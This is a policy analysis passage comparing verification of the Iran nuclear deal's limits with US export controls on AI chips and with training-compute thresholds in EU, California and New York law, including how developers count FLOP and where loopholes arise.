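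Nobody disputed the measurement, but people disagreed about whether Iran had broken a rule. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American think tank critical of Iran's compliance, called it a violation in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Fourth Iran Deal Report*. The institute saw no excuse, since Iran had kept producing for two weeks after reaching the cap and could have poured the surplus into a river. The State Department (2016) agreed that Iran had "slightly exceeded" its limit. But Murphy (2016), in *Iran once again exceeds a nuclear deal limit*, called 130 tonnes a "soft limit". The deal's text supports him, because it required Iran to make heavy water beyond its estimated needs available for export but set no deadline for finding a buyer. The excess had no practical importance. Even the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Concerns about a Reduction of Transparency in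 IAEA Reporting*, which accused Iran of exceeding the limit on purpose, accepted that it did not materially affect the breakout time.

The uranium cap was harder to apply because the parties had to decide what to count. The annex excluded Russian-made reactor fuel, as well as fuel made in Iran if a technical group decided that nobody could readily turn it back into gas. Some low-enriched uranium was also stuck in the equipment of a powder plant at Isfahan. In February 2016 the IAEA counted 20 to 40 kilograms that Iran said it could recover. In January 2017 the Joint Commission (2017), the body of all the parties that oversaw the deal, decided that uranium there which met its test for being "unrecoverable" was not part of the stockpile. Ynet, an Israeli news site, reported the next month that Iran's stock had dropped to about half the cap, after recently coming close to it. Iran had not shipped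 the excluded uranium abroad or diluted it.

Before that decision, Albright and Stricker had reported in *JCPOA Exemptions Revealed* that the commission secretly granted exemptions before the deal took effect. These covered some low-enriched uranium, some uranium enriched to near 20 percent, part of the heavy water, and several large shielded rooms for handling radioactive material. In The Jerusalem Post's *White House slams report of secret Iran deal exemptions*, an American official replied that Iran had "never" been over 300 kilograms. Both accounts could be accurate, because the official was counting under the commission's rules, and the critics objected to those rules.

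The governments published the documents in December 2016. According to RFE/RL's *Iran, World Powers Release Restricted Nuclear Documents* (2016), they concerned what was left of more than 100 kilograms of waste containing low-enriched uranium. The Wisconsin Project's *The real problem with Iran's nuclear exemptions is secrecy* argued that the exemptions looked minor, but that the commission could secretly grant more serious ones. That criticism holds even if every exemption was technically sound, because while the counting rules were secret, an outsider who knew both the cap and the IAEA's figure for the stock could not tell how much uranium Iran had.

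### The breaches of July 2019

The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions. A year later President Hassan Rouhani announced that Iran would no longer observe the stockpile cap. He said Iran would exceed the enrichment ceiling in 60 days unless the remaining parties delivered sanctions relief, according to the Arms Control Association's *With Further Nuclear Moves, Iran Seeks to Leverage Promised Sanctions Relief*.

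On 1 July 2019 Iran's foreign minister said that the stock had passed 300 kilograms. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2019) confirmed this the same day, reporting 205.0 kilograms of uranium against a limit of 202.8. If the IAEA's benchmark error of 0.2 percent applies to the stock, the excess of about 1.1 percent was more than five standard deviations, so measurement error is not a plausible explanation. But the finding did depend on counting 6.2 kilograms of uranium in scrap, without which Iran would have been under the limit.

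Iran exceeded the 3.67 percent enrichment limit a week later. On 7 July it gave the IAEA new design information for enrichment up to 5 percent, and on 8 July it reported a level of about 4.5 percent. That day the IAEA used its online monitors to verify that the level was above the limit, and took samples for a more exact figure. Metzler (2019) reported in *UN Atomic Watchdog* that the stockpile had grown to 241.6 kilograms by 19 August. At that rate of growth, Iran would have crossed the stockpile limit only about three days before inspectors confirmed it.

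The United States and the Soviet Union argued for years about the yields of nuclear tests, whereas inspectors in Iran confirmed each breach within a day of Iran's announcement. The confirmations show that the instruments were quick and accurate. They are weaker evidence of how well the instruments would have worked against a government trying to deceive inspectors, because Iran wanted its breaches known.

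The speed of confirmation had little effect on what followed. Iran's foreign minister said the deal gave Iran the right to exceed the cap, according to RFE/RL's *UN Watchdog Verifies Iran Exceeded Cap On Uranium Stockpile* (2019), and Iran presented its steps as retaliation for the American withdrawal. At the end of August, the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) judged that the breaches were reversible and did not significantly change Iran's breakout time. The other parties had to decide whether to punish a small, certain breach at the risk of losing the deal and its inspections. They kept talking, and UN sanctions did not return for another six years.

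### Fordow and the sites Iran had not declared

Fordow is an enrichment plant inside a mountain near the city of Qom, which makes it hard to attack. The deal barred Iran from enriching uranium or keeping any nuclear material there for 15 years. Natanz was to be Iran's only enrichment site. Iran could leave up to 1,044 centrifuges in one wing of Fordow, some of them for separating non-radioactive elements, but it had to remove much of the pipework for uranium gas.

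The ban on enrichment at Fordow applied whatever the purpose, unlike the clause on Soviet radars. Inspectors did not need to know how much uranium was present, since any amount was a breach. The IAEA first had to record the uranium left over from earlier work, because old traces could otherwise have been mistaken for a breach. It reported in 2016 that Iran was complying with the clause. In November 2019 Iran openly resumed enrichment at Fordow as another step in its retaliation.

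A clause that confines enrichment to Natanz makes an enrichment plant anywhere else illegal, but inspectors still have to find it. If the IAEA suspected activity at an undeclared site, it had to explain its concern and ask Iran for clarification before requesting access. If the two sides could not settle the matter within 14 days of the request, the Joint Commission had 7 days to advise on a solution, by five votes out of eight if necessary, and Iran had 3 more days to carry it out. The United States, the European Union and the three European governments could therefore outvote Iran, Russia and China. A government could remove equipment in those 24 days, but removing every trace of uranium would be much harder.

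The most serious finding against Iran concerned undeclared sites and did not involve any of the deal's four numerical limits. The IAEA (2025) maintained its assessment that Iran had carried out undeclared nuclear activities at Marivan. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, the older and permanent treaty under which the IAEA checks its nuclear material. *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), the Iranian news site Tabnak's text of a later IAEA report, attributes the finding to Iran's repeated failures since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and activities at several undeclared locations.

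### What inspectors lost after 2021

On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped carrying out the deal altogether, according to the IAEA (2025). In June 2022 it removed all the cameras and other equipment the agency had installed under the deal. The IAEA (2025) concluded that it had lost "continuity of knowledge" about centrifuges, their rotors and bellows, heavy water and ore concentrate, and could not restore it. Continuity of knowledge is an unbroken record of where things are and what has happened to them. Once the record has a gap, inspectors cannot know whether Iran built more centrifuges during that time than it presents to them.

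Inspectors still had access to Iran's declared uranium under the safeguards agreement, so they could measure the stock as it grew. By the June 2025 strikes, Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent. By the calculation above, that is enough for about ten bombs, each needing only about 110 more SWU. A hidden plant with 500 IR-1 centrifuges, a tenth of what the deal allowed at Natanz, could do the remaining enrichment for one bomb in three months. The old breakout estimate had assumed that Iran would use its declared plant, where inspectors could see it.

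Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the day after the non-compliance finding, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The IAEA halted its inspections and then withdrew its staff for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, and Iran's foreign minister agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo in September, but Iran declared that agreement void on 20 November.

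France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the deal's procedure for restoring UN sanctions in August 2025, and the sanctions returned on 28 September. Under the procedure, sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so neither Russia nor China could block them with a veto. Iran, Russia and China rejected the result as invalid. The IAEA's board nevertheless asked the agency to resume reporting on Iran's compliance with six Security Council resolutions that had ended in January 2016 (IAEA 2026). The negotiators had designed an unusually strong penalty, but by the time the European governments used it, Iran had been in open breach for six years and its main enrichment plants were in ruins.

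A second war began on 28 February 2026. Inspectors visited the Bushehr nuclear power station in September, but Iran has not let them into any of the bombed sites. Also in September, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency reported on 13 November 2026 that inspectors could not verify the 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or another 8,599.6 kilograms at lower levels, and that it could not conclude that Iran had kept the material in peaceful use, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. As Tabnak points out, this does not prove that Iran has diverted any of it.

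The agency has also admitted that it doesn't know the exact location of one of Iran's enrichment plants or whether the plant holds nuclear material (CNA, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Iran declared the new plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing started that day. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Grossi thinks much of the most highly enriched uranium is too.

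Grossi has proposed a gradual return to inspections. Vestnik Kavkaza's *Moscow, Tehran, Beijing name condition for IAEA operations resumption in Iran* reports that Russia, China and Iran insist that hostilities and threats of further attack must end first. If inspectors return, they can weigh and sample whatever uranium Iran shows them and compare the amount with the last verified figures. A shortfall could mean that Iran had moved some of the uranium to a secret plant, or only that the bombing had buried or scattered it.

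## Performance limits on AI chips in American export controls

The American limits on the AI chips China can buy are unilateral rules that China has never accepted, unlike the enrichment limits Iran agreed to. They bind the companies that make and sell the chips, and do not require China to make declarations or accept inspections. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, introduced the limits in October 2022 and has revised them several times, usually after Nvidia or its Chinese customers found a way around them.

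BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) describes its purpose as restricting China's access to advanced computing for nuclear weapons development, intelligence and surveillance. Older American rules on support for foreign weapons programmes applied only when a company knew how its product would be used. BIS argued that China's policy of combining civilian and military research made this hard to determine. It therefore restricted chips by their performance, a proxy that sellers can check before shipping.

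### Four measures of a chip

BIS has used four measurements at different times:

- Total processing performance (TPP) is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on.
- Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres.
- Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, in gigabytes per second (GB/s).
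- Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with its own memory, also in GB/s.

An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so the product is almost the same. A manufacturer therefore gains nothing by quoting the speed at a different bit length.

The counting rules leave little room for dispute. A company must use the highest performance that the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. It must exclude the gain from sparsity, a feature that lets a chip skip some multiplications by zero and doubles the H100's advertised speed.

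Anyone can look up a chip's rated speed, so limits on chip performance avoid the measurement errors of the nuclear test dispute. But this precision also helps manufacturers, who can disable part of a chip to bring it just 1 percent below the limit. Weapon designers had to leave a larger margin below 150 kilotons.

### The A800 and the H800

Under the 2022 rule, a company needed a licence to send China a chip that had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and an interconnect bandwidth of at least 600 GB/s. BIS would normally refuse the licence. The chip limits took effect two weeks after BIS announced them. BIS defended the short notice in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), arguing that six months' notice would have let Chinese buyers stock up on chipmaking equipment and supercomputer parts. The delay before the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests took effect had allowed a similar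 rush of large tests.

The limits closely match Nvidia's A100, a popular training chip from 2020. It has a TPP of 4,992, 4 percent above the first limit, and an interconnect bandwidth of exactly 600 GB/s. The newer H100 is far above both limits, with an interconnect bandwidth of 900 GB/s.

A chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits, so Nvidia had to lower just one of the two figures. It made versions for China, the A800 and H800, that kept the full computing speed but had an interconnect bandwidth of 400 GB/s. The H800 was legal even though its TPP was more than three times the limit.

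| Chip | TPP | Interconnect (GB/s) | Licence for China under 2022 limits? | Under 2023 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

Interconnect bandwidth matters because the chips in a large training run must constantly exchange results. Suppose each training step requires an H100 to calculate for 200 milliseconds and exchange 20 gigabytes with its neighbours. The exchange takes 22 milliseconds at the H100's 900 GB/s and 50 at the H800's 400 GB/s, so the whole step takes about 13 percent longer on an H800. If the chip can calculate and communicate at the same time, the slower connection may add no time. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

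### The 2023 limits and the H20

In October 2023 BIS dropped the interconnect test. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that Nvidia had designed its chips for China around that test. A TPP of 4,800 was now enough by itself to require a licence. BIS also added limits on weaker chips. Export Compliance Daily quotes the agency's explanation that chips below the old limits were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications".

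The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that performance density was meant to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with many smaller ones. For chips sold for data centres, the two measures work together:

| TPP | Needs a licence if performance density is |
|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | Any value: no licence needed |
| 1,600 to just under 2,400 | 3.2 or more |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 or more |
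| 4,800 or more | Any value: licence always needed |

A chip with a TPP of 2,300 therefore escapes the controls only if it has more than 719 square millimetres of silicon, nearly as much as an H100. Seven such chips would roughly match an H100's computing speed but use more than six times as much silicon, which makes the substitution expensive but still possible.

The rule also depended on whether a company had designed or marketed a chip for data centres. Gaming chips with a TPP below 4,800 were exempt. The dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar similarly depended on the radar's intended purpose, but a company's marketing is much easier to examine than a government's plans for a radar.

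Nvidia responded with the H20. Its TPP of 2,368 is 1.3 percent below the 2,400 threshold. Its performance density is only 2.9 because its die is as large as the H100's (about 814 square millimetres). A buyer would need nearly seven H20s to match the computing speed of one H100.

But the 2023 rule did not limit memory bandwidth, and the H20's is about 4,000 GB/s, compared with 3,350 for the H100. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), a language model has to read most or all of its weights from memory. If a model takes up 70 GB and serves one user at a time, memory bandwidth limits an H100 to about 48 tokens per second and an H20 to about 57. The H20 was therefore good for inference, though poor for training. Inference performance mattered more as developers began to let models compute for longer on each question.

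Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes a December 2024 rule that added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use. The rule made it harder for Chinese companies to build their own AI chips, but Nvidia could still sell the H20 with its memory attached. In April 2025 the US government closed this gap by requiring a licence for the H20 and for other chips that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026).

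### Licences for the H200

The government soon relaxed its position. Hindustan Times' *U.S. Plans to Approve Export of Nvidia’s H200 Chip to China* reports that the Trump administration approved H20 sales in exchange for 15 percent of the proceeds, and that China then told its companies not to use the chip, citing security concerns. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a version of the H100 with faster memory.

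BIS (2026) put this into effect in January with two new limits. It would judge licence applications case by case, instead of presuming refusal, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The 2023 limits still determined which chips needed a licence.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Case-by-case review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 | Yes |
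| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The TPP of AMD's chip is less than half a percent below the threshold, and BIS named both it and the H200 as examples. As with the 1972 limit on radars, officials appear to have chosen the number to fit existing products. The threshold is more than four times the 4,800 at which BIS had presumed refusal since 2022, though there was no sign that a chip of a given speed had become less useful to a weapons laboratory. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, argued that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen American technology, which is a commercial aim as well as a security one.

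The conditions added a requirement that an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips before export, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026), so BIS no longer relied only on the manufacturer's figures. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use, and that the chips were subject to a 25 percent tariff when they passed through the United States.

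Nvidia shipped few chips to China at first. In the quarter ending 25 October 2026, it sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200. *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026) puts Nvidia's total data-centre revenue for the quarter at $107.6 billion, so these sales made up about 2 percent of it. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments, but did not explain why.

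Beijing had by then restricted imports of the H200 to reduce China's dependence on American technology. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, a Reuters report, says that about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, and that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so it was Beijing that was holding these chips back. Even 10,000 H200s could perform about 10^25 operations in a month at 40 percent of their peak speed. Unlike some proposals for AI agreements, the chip rules do not limit the size of a training run.

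### Did the limits fail?

Critics can point to the A800, H800 and H20 as evidence that the limits failed. Each time BIS set a limit, Nvidia designed a chip that complied with it and was still useful. BIS took a year to respond to the first redesign and about 18 months to the second, and Chinese companies could buy the chips in the meantime.

The same chips can also be evidence that the limits worked. Nvidia would not have made a slower product for a large market unless it had to. On this view, a limit is supposed to change what companies sell, and Nvidia showed that it took the limits seriously by keeping its chips just under them.

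The H800 supports the critics, because its buyers kept all of the H100's computing speed and DeepSeek's results suggest that good engineers could cope with the slower interconnect. The H20 supports the defenders, at least for training, because its buyers lost 85 percent of that speed. Both chips stayed within the limits BIS had set, but each remained useful because of a quantity that BIS had not limited.

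Sales figures cannot settle the argument. Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025) reports that China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 26 percent in 2021 to 13 percent in 2024. The share fell because sales elsewhere grew faster, while revenue from China rose from $7.1 billion to $17.1 billion. Revenue also doesn't show how much computing power China would have bought without the rules.

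BIS could revise its limits quickly because it needed nobody's consent. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that the Biden administration updated the controls every year. Treaty parties would have had to negotiate each change with the country that benefited from the gap. But one government could also loosen the limits alone, as the Trump administration did for the H200.

### Renting chips abroad

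Chinese companies can train models on chips they rent. The 2023 rule required a licence to send restricted chips to Chinese-owned data centres in other countries, but did not clearly cover foreign-owned data centres that rented their chips to Chinese customers. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips while data centres there served Chinese customers.

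BIS addressed rentals in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that will give a company headquartered in China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this threshold to about 750 H100s. At 40 percent of peak speed, they would take about 13 months to perform 10^25 operations.

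This limit applies to a customer's total computing capacity, which is closer to what BIS cares about than the speed of one chip. It is harder to check than a chip's TPP, which is listed in a brochure, because only the data centre knows who is renting its chips, and the customer may be a shell company. BIS therefore expects suppliers to keep records of how data centres check who owns and controls their customers. The rule adds together the capacity of data centres that share computing resources or workloads, so a company cannot avoid it by splitting one training run between two sites. The company might still be able to rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites for separate projects.

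### Smuggled chips

Smugglers evade the limits by getting restricted chips into China without a licence. In a 2025 paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Such estimates are very uncertain because they rely on partial evidence, such as press reports of individual deals.

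Prosecutions provide firmer evidence about individual cases but cover only the schemes that investigators find. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with illegally transferring $2.5 billion of American servers and AI technology to China, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik (2026), citing the American broadcaster NBC. If all of that money was spent on eight-chip servers at an assumed $300,000 each, it would have bought about 67,000 chips. The charges are allegations, but one case of that size would suggest that the bottom of the 2024 range is too low for later years.

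The November 2026 rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS thinks buyers there are unusually likely to pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A licence gives BIS a record of a chip's intended destination, but someone still has to check whether the chip stayed there.

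### Checking where a chip is

One method of checking a chip's location measures how long the chip takes to answer a message from a server at a known location. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 3 milliseconds or less, the chip can be no more than 300 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, such a chip cannot be in China, because a round trip to Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, would take at least 20 milliseconds.

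Slow equipment and indirect cable routes can make a chip seem further away than it is, but nothing can make the signal travel faster. Errors therefore produce false alarms rather than missed violations, unlike errors in seismic estimates, which could go in either direction. The method is less useful near a border. Hanoi is about 150 kilometres from China, and a signal can make the round trip in 1.5 milliseconds, less than the delay that ordinary network equipment may add.

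The server also has to verify that the reply came from the right chip. Each chip can sign its replies with a secret digital key, but a smuggler who extracts the key could leave a small device in Singapore to answer for a chip in Shanghai. A smuggler could also disconnect the chip from the internet. Its silence would be suspicious, but the chip could also have broken or its owner could have put it in storage.

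A simpler approach is registration, where the owner reports the location of each chip. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Inspectors could then compare the declaration with what they found at the site, as with Iran's declared uranium.

The proposed Chip Security Act would require exporters to use some method of this kind. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements and location signals as the options. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. His account is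 second-hand, and the representatives put nothing in writing, but it is consistent with a December 2025 Reuters report that Nvidia had built optional software to estimate a chip's location from signal delays. Three security companies have also endorsed the bill, though they develop location technology and would profit from the requirements.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), a blog post by a writer with no legal training, raises a more practical objection. Under the version of the bill a House committee passed in March 2026, "periodic" inspections could satisfy the requirement without any location signals. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming may be able to hide smuggling by borrowing other chips to show them. Short-notice visits, like those under the 1987 missile treaty, would make that harder. The Commerce Department would choose the method and have up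 to a year to impose it.

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to include the act in the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the bill, and American law did not yet require exported AI chips to report their location.

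## Training-compute thresholds in European and American law

Unlike the American chip rules, laws in the European Union, California and New York apply to the training itself. They allow large training runs, but a developer that crosses the threshold must test its model, publish documents or report accidents. Developers count their own FLOP. These laws are an easier test of reliable FLOP counting than a treaty would be, because courts can punish a company that lies.

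### What each threshold triggers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its strictest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the figure was meant to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were developing.

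The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to apply the threshold. They do not bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A developer estimates the total compute before its main pre-training run. If the estimate is over the threshold, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and describing its method. Otherwise, it must keep tracking the total, since later training also counts. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

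A lower threshold helps to decide whether a model is general-purpose, a classification that brings lighter duties such as technical documentation and a copyright policy. The Commission's indicative test is whether a model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can produce language or turn text into images or video. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, shows that the draft figure was 10^22. The Commission raised it after deciding that its smallest examples, which academic and non-profit groups had trained for research, were unrepresentative. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP is still not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech.

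California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26 operations. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above that threshold, and adds duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that New York's governor signed amendments in March 2026 to align the state's RAISE Act with California's law.

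The earliest of these thresholds were in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required companies to report to the Commerce Department on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) found no known model above 10^26 at the end of 2024, so the order's general threshold probably never applied to a finished model.

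| Rule | Threshold | What crossing it triggers | What the developer must report about compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Model evaluations, risk reduction, cybersecurity, reports of serious incidents | Its estimate, to the Commission |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | A public report on each new model; incident reports within 15 days; a published safety framework from large developers | Nothing |
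| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10^26 | Much the same, but incident reports within 72 hours | Nothing, unless the state asks |
| US order of 2023 | 10^26 | Reports on training, security and safety tests | Planned and current training, to the Commerce Department |

The revenue test in the two state laws lets some developers avoid the heavier duties. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimated that renting chips for a 10^26 run would cost about $70 million. That assumes very efficient use of the chips, and at 40 percent of an H100's peak speed the cost would be about $126 million. A start-up could raise either sum from investors without earning any revenue. New York's original act would have covered such a company because it defined a large developer by more than $100 million of compute spending, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act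 for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

### Two ways to count

The Commission lets developers use any method that is accurate enough, and describes two. The first starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the time in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed in FLOP/s, and U is utilisation, the share of that peak the chips achieve on average. The second starts from the model:

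C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens in the training data, counting repeats. The 6 is roughly the number of arithmetic operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition as the token passes forward through the model. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, which adds four more operations.

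DeepSeek has published enough about its V3 model to try both. Training used about 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the H100's peak speed of about 989 trillion FLOP/s. The model is a "mixture of experts" with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses only about 37 billion for any one token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

| Method | Assumption | Result (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 37 billion active parameters | 3.3 × 10^24 |
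| Hardware | 40 percent utilisation | 4.0 × 10^24 |
| Hardware | 50 percent utilisation | 5.0 × 10^24 |
| Model, misapplied | All 671 billion parameters | 6.0 × 10^25 |

The first two results differ by about a fifth, and a utilisation of 33 percent would make them equal. Outsiders have to guess the utilisation, but DeepSeek can measure it. The last row is wrong because the formula is for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. It puts the model at six times the EU threshold, while the other methods put it at half the threshold or less.

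The model formula also omits the computation needed to compare each token with the others in the text, which grows with the length of the text. The Commission treats this as negligible if the model's parameter count is much larger than one-twelfth of the number of tokens it reads at once. Any modern language model easily meets that condition. But the 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues that the Commission cites applies the condition to the model's width, the number of values it uses to represent each token. A model with a width of 8,000 that trains on texts of 96,000 tokens would need 50 to 100 percent more computation than the formula gives. Developers usually train on such long texts only in a short final stage, which limits the error.

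The two methods can give very different results for small models. One of the Commission's examples, "Model H", has a billion parameters and took 370,000 H100-hours to train. Assuming 50 percent utilisation, the Commission puts its training compute at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. To get the same result from the formula based on parameters and tokens, the model would have needed about 108 trillion tokens, three times as many as any other model on the Commission's list. The description matches Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, which has 1.23 billion parameters and was trained on up to 9 trillion tokens. With those numbers, the formula gives 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of the Commission's figure and below the 10^23 criterion. Actual utilisation may have been far below 50 percent, or the chip-hours may include work that the token count leaves out.

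### A tolerance of 30 percent

The European Commission accepts an estimate if the developer judges it accurate to within 30 percent. A developer that honestly estimates 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP does not have to notify the Commission, although the true figure could be as high as 1.29 × 10^25. The tolerance is close to the factor of 1.3 uncertainty that the Reagan administration claimed for measuring the yield of a nuclear test with a cable placed beside it. That uncertainty came from measuring another country's test, whereas an AI developer has complete records of its own training run.

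The 30 percent tolerance does little harm by itself, since a model trained with that much more compute is only slightly more capable. But if one method gives 9 × 10^24 and the other 1.1 × 10^25, a developer can defend the lower figure, which is below the threshold. The Commission requires developers to document their assumptions, so a regulator could ask for the records and see how a developer reached its figure.

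### Which computation counts

The counting rules can change the total by much more than 30 percent. The Commission generally wants developers to include all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. The two state laws, in identical wording, cover the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". They don't address most of the disputed items.

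| Item | EU guidelines | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Count | Count |
| Generating synthetic data | Counts unless the data are public | Not mentioned |
| Training a "teacher" model for distillation | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Failed experiments | Do not count | Not mentioned |
| Merged models | The training of each one counts | Perhaps a "material modification" |
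| Low-precision arithmetic | Every operation counts the same | No adjustment for precision; integer operations count too |

Synthetic data are training examples that a model has written. If a developer generates 100 examples and keeps the best 10, the Commission counts the computation for all 100. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem and training favours the better ones. The guidelines do not mention these attempts, but the rule on discarded examples suggests that the computation for them counts. The computation used to train a separate model to score the attempts does not count.

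The exemption for public data exists because a developer may not be able to tell synthetic text on the internet from any other text. But a developer could also use it to generate data, publish them and leave the computation that produced them out of its total. Few companies would want to give their training data to competitors, but one close to the threshold might. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) would also exempt free public resources, but suggests that regulators still count anything the developer itself released in roughly the previous six months.

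Failed experiments are exempt because they contribute only through what the staff learn from them. It is less clear how to treat a training run that crashes and restarts. The lost work did not contribute to the model, but the chip-hours include it, so a developer that uses the hardware formula has to subtract it or report too much. Casper and colleagues would count discarded work, because developers could otherwise label compute-heavy parts of a project as failures.

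Unlike the chip rules, the training laws do not adjust for low-precision arithmetic. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers performs the same number of operations in perhaps half the time, so an outsider who knows the chip-hours but not the precision could misjudge the number of operations by a factor of two.

Distillation leaves the largest gap. A developer trains a large teacher model, then trains a smaller student model on the teacher's outputs. Suppose the teacher has 100 billion parameters and is trained on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Using it to generate a trillion tokens of private data takes another 2 × 10^23, because running a finished model needs only the forward pass. A student with 20 billion parameters is then trained on 10 trillion tokens, including the generated ones, which takes 1.2 × 10^24. The student's official total includes generating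 the data but not training the teacher, so it is 1.4 × 10^24, a seventh of the EU threshold, although the whole project took almost ten times as much. If the developer never puts the teacher on the European market, it may not have to notify the Commission about either model.

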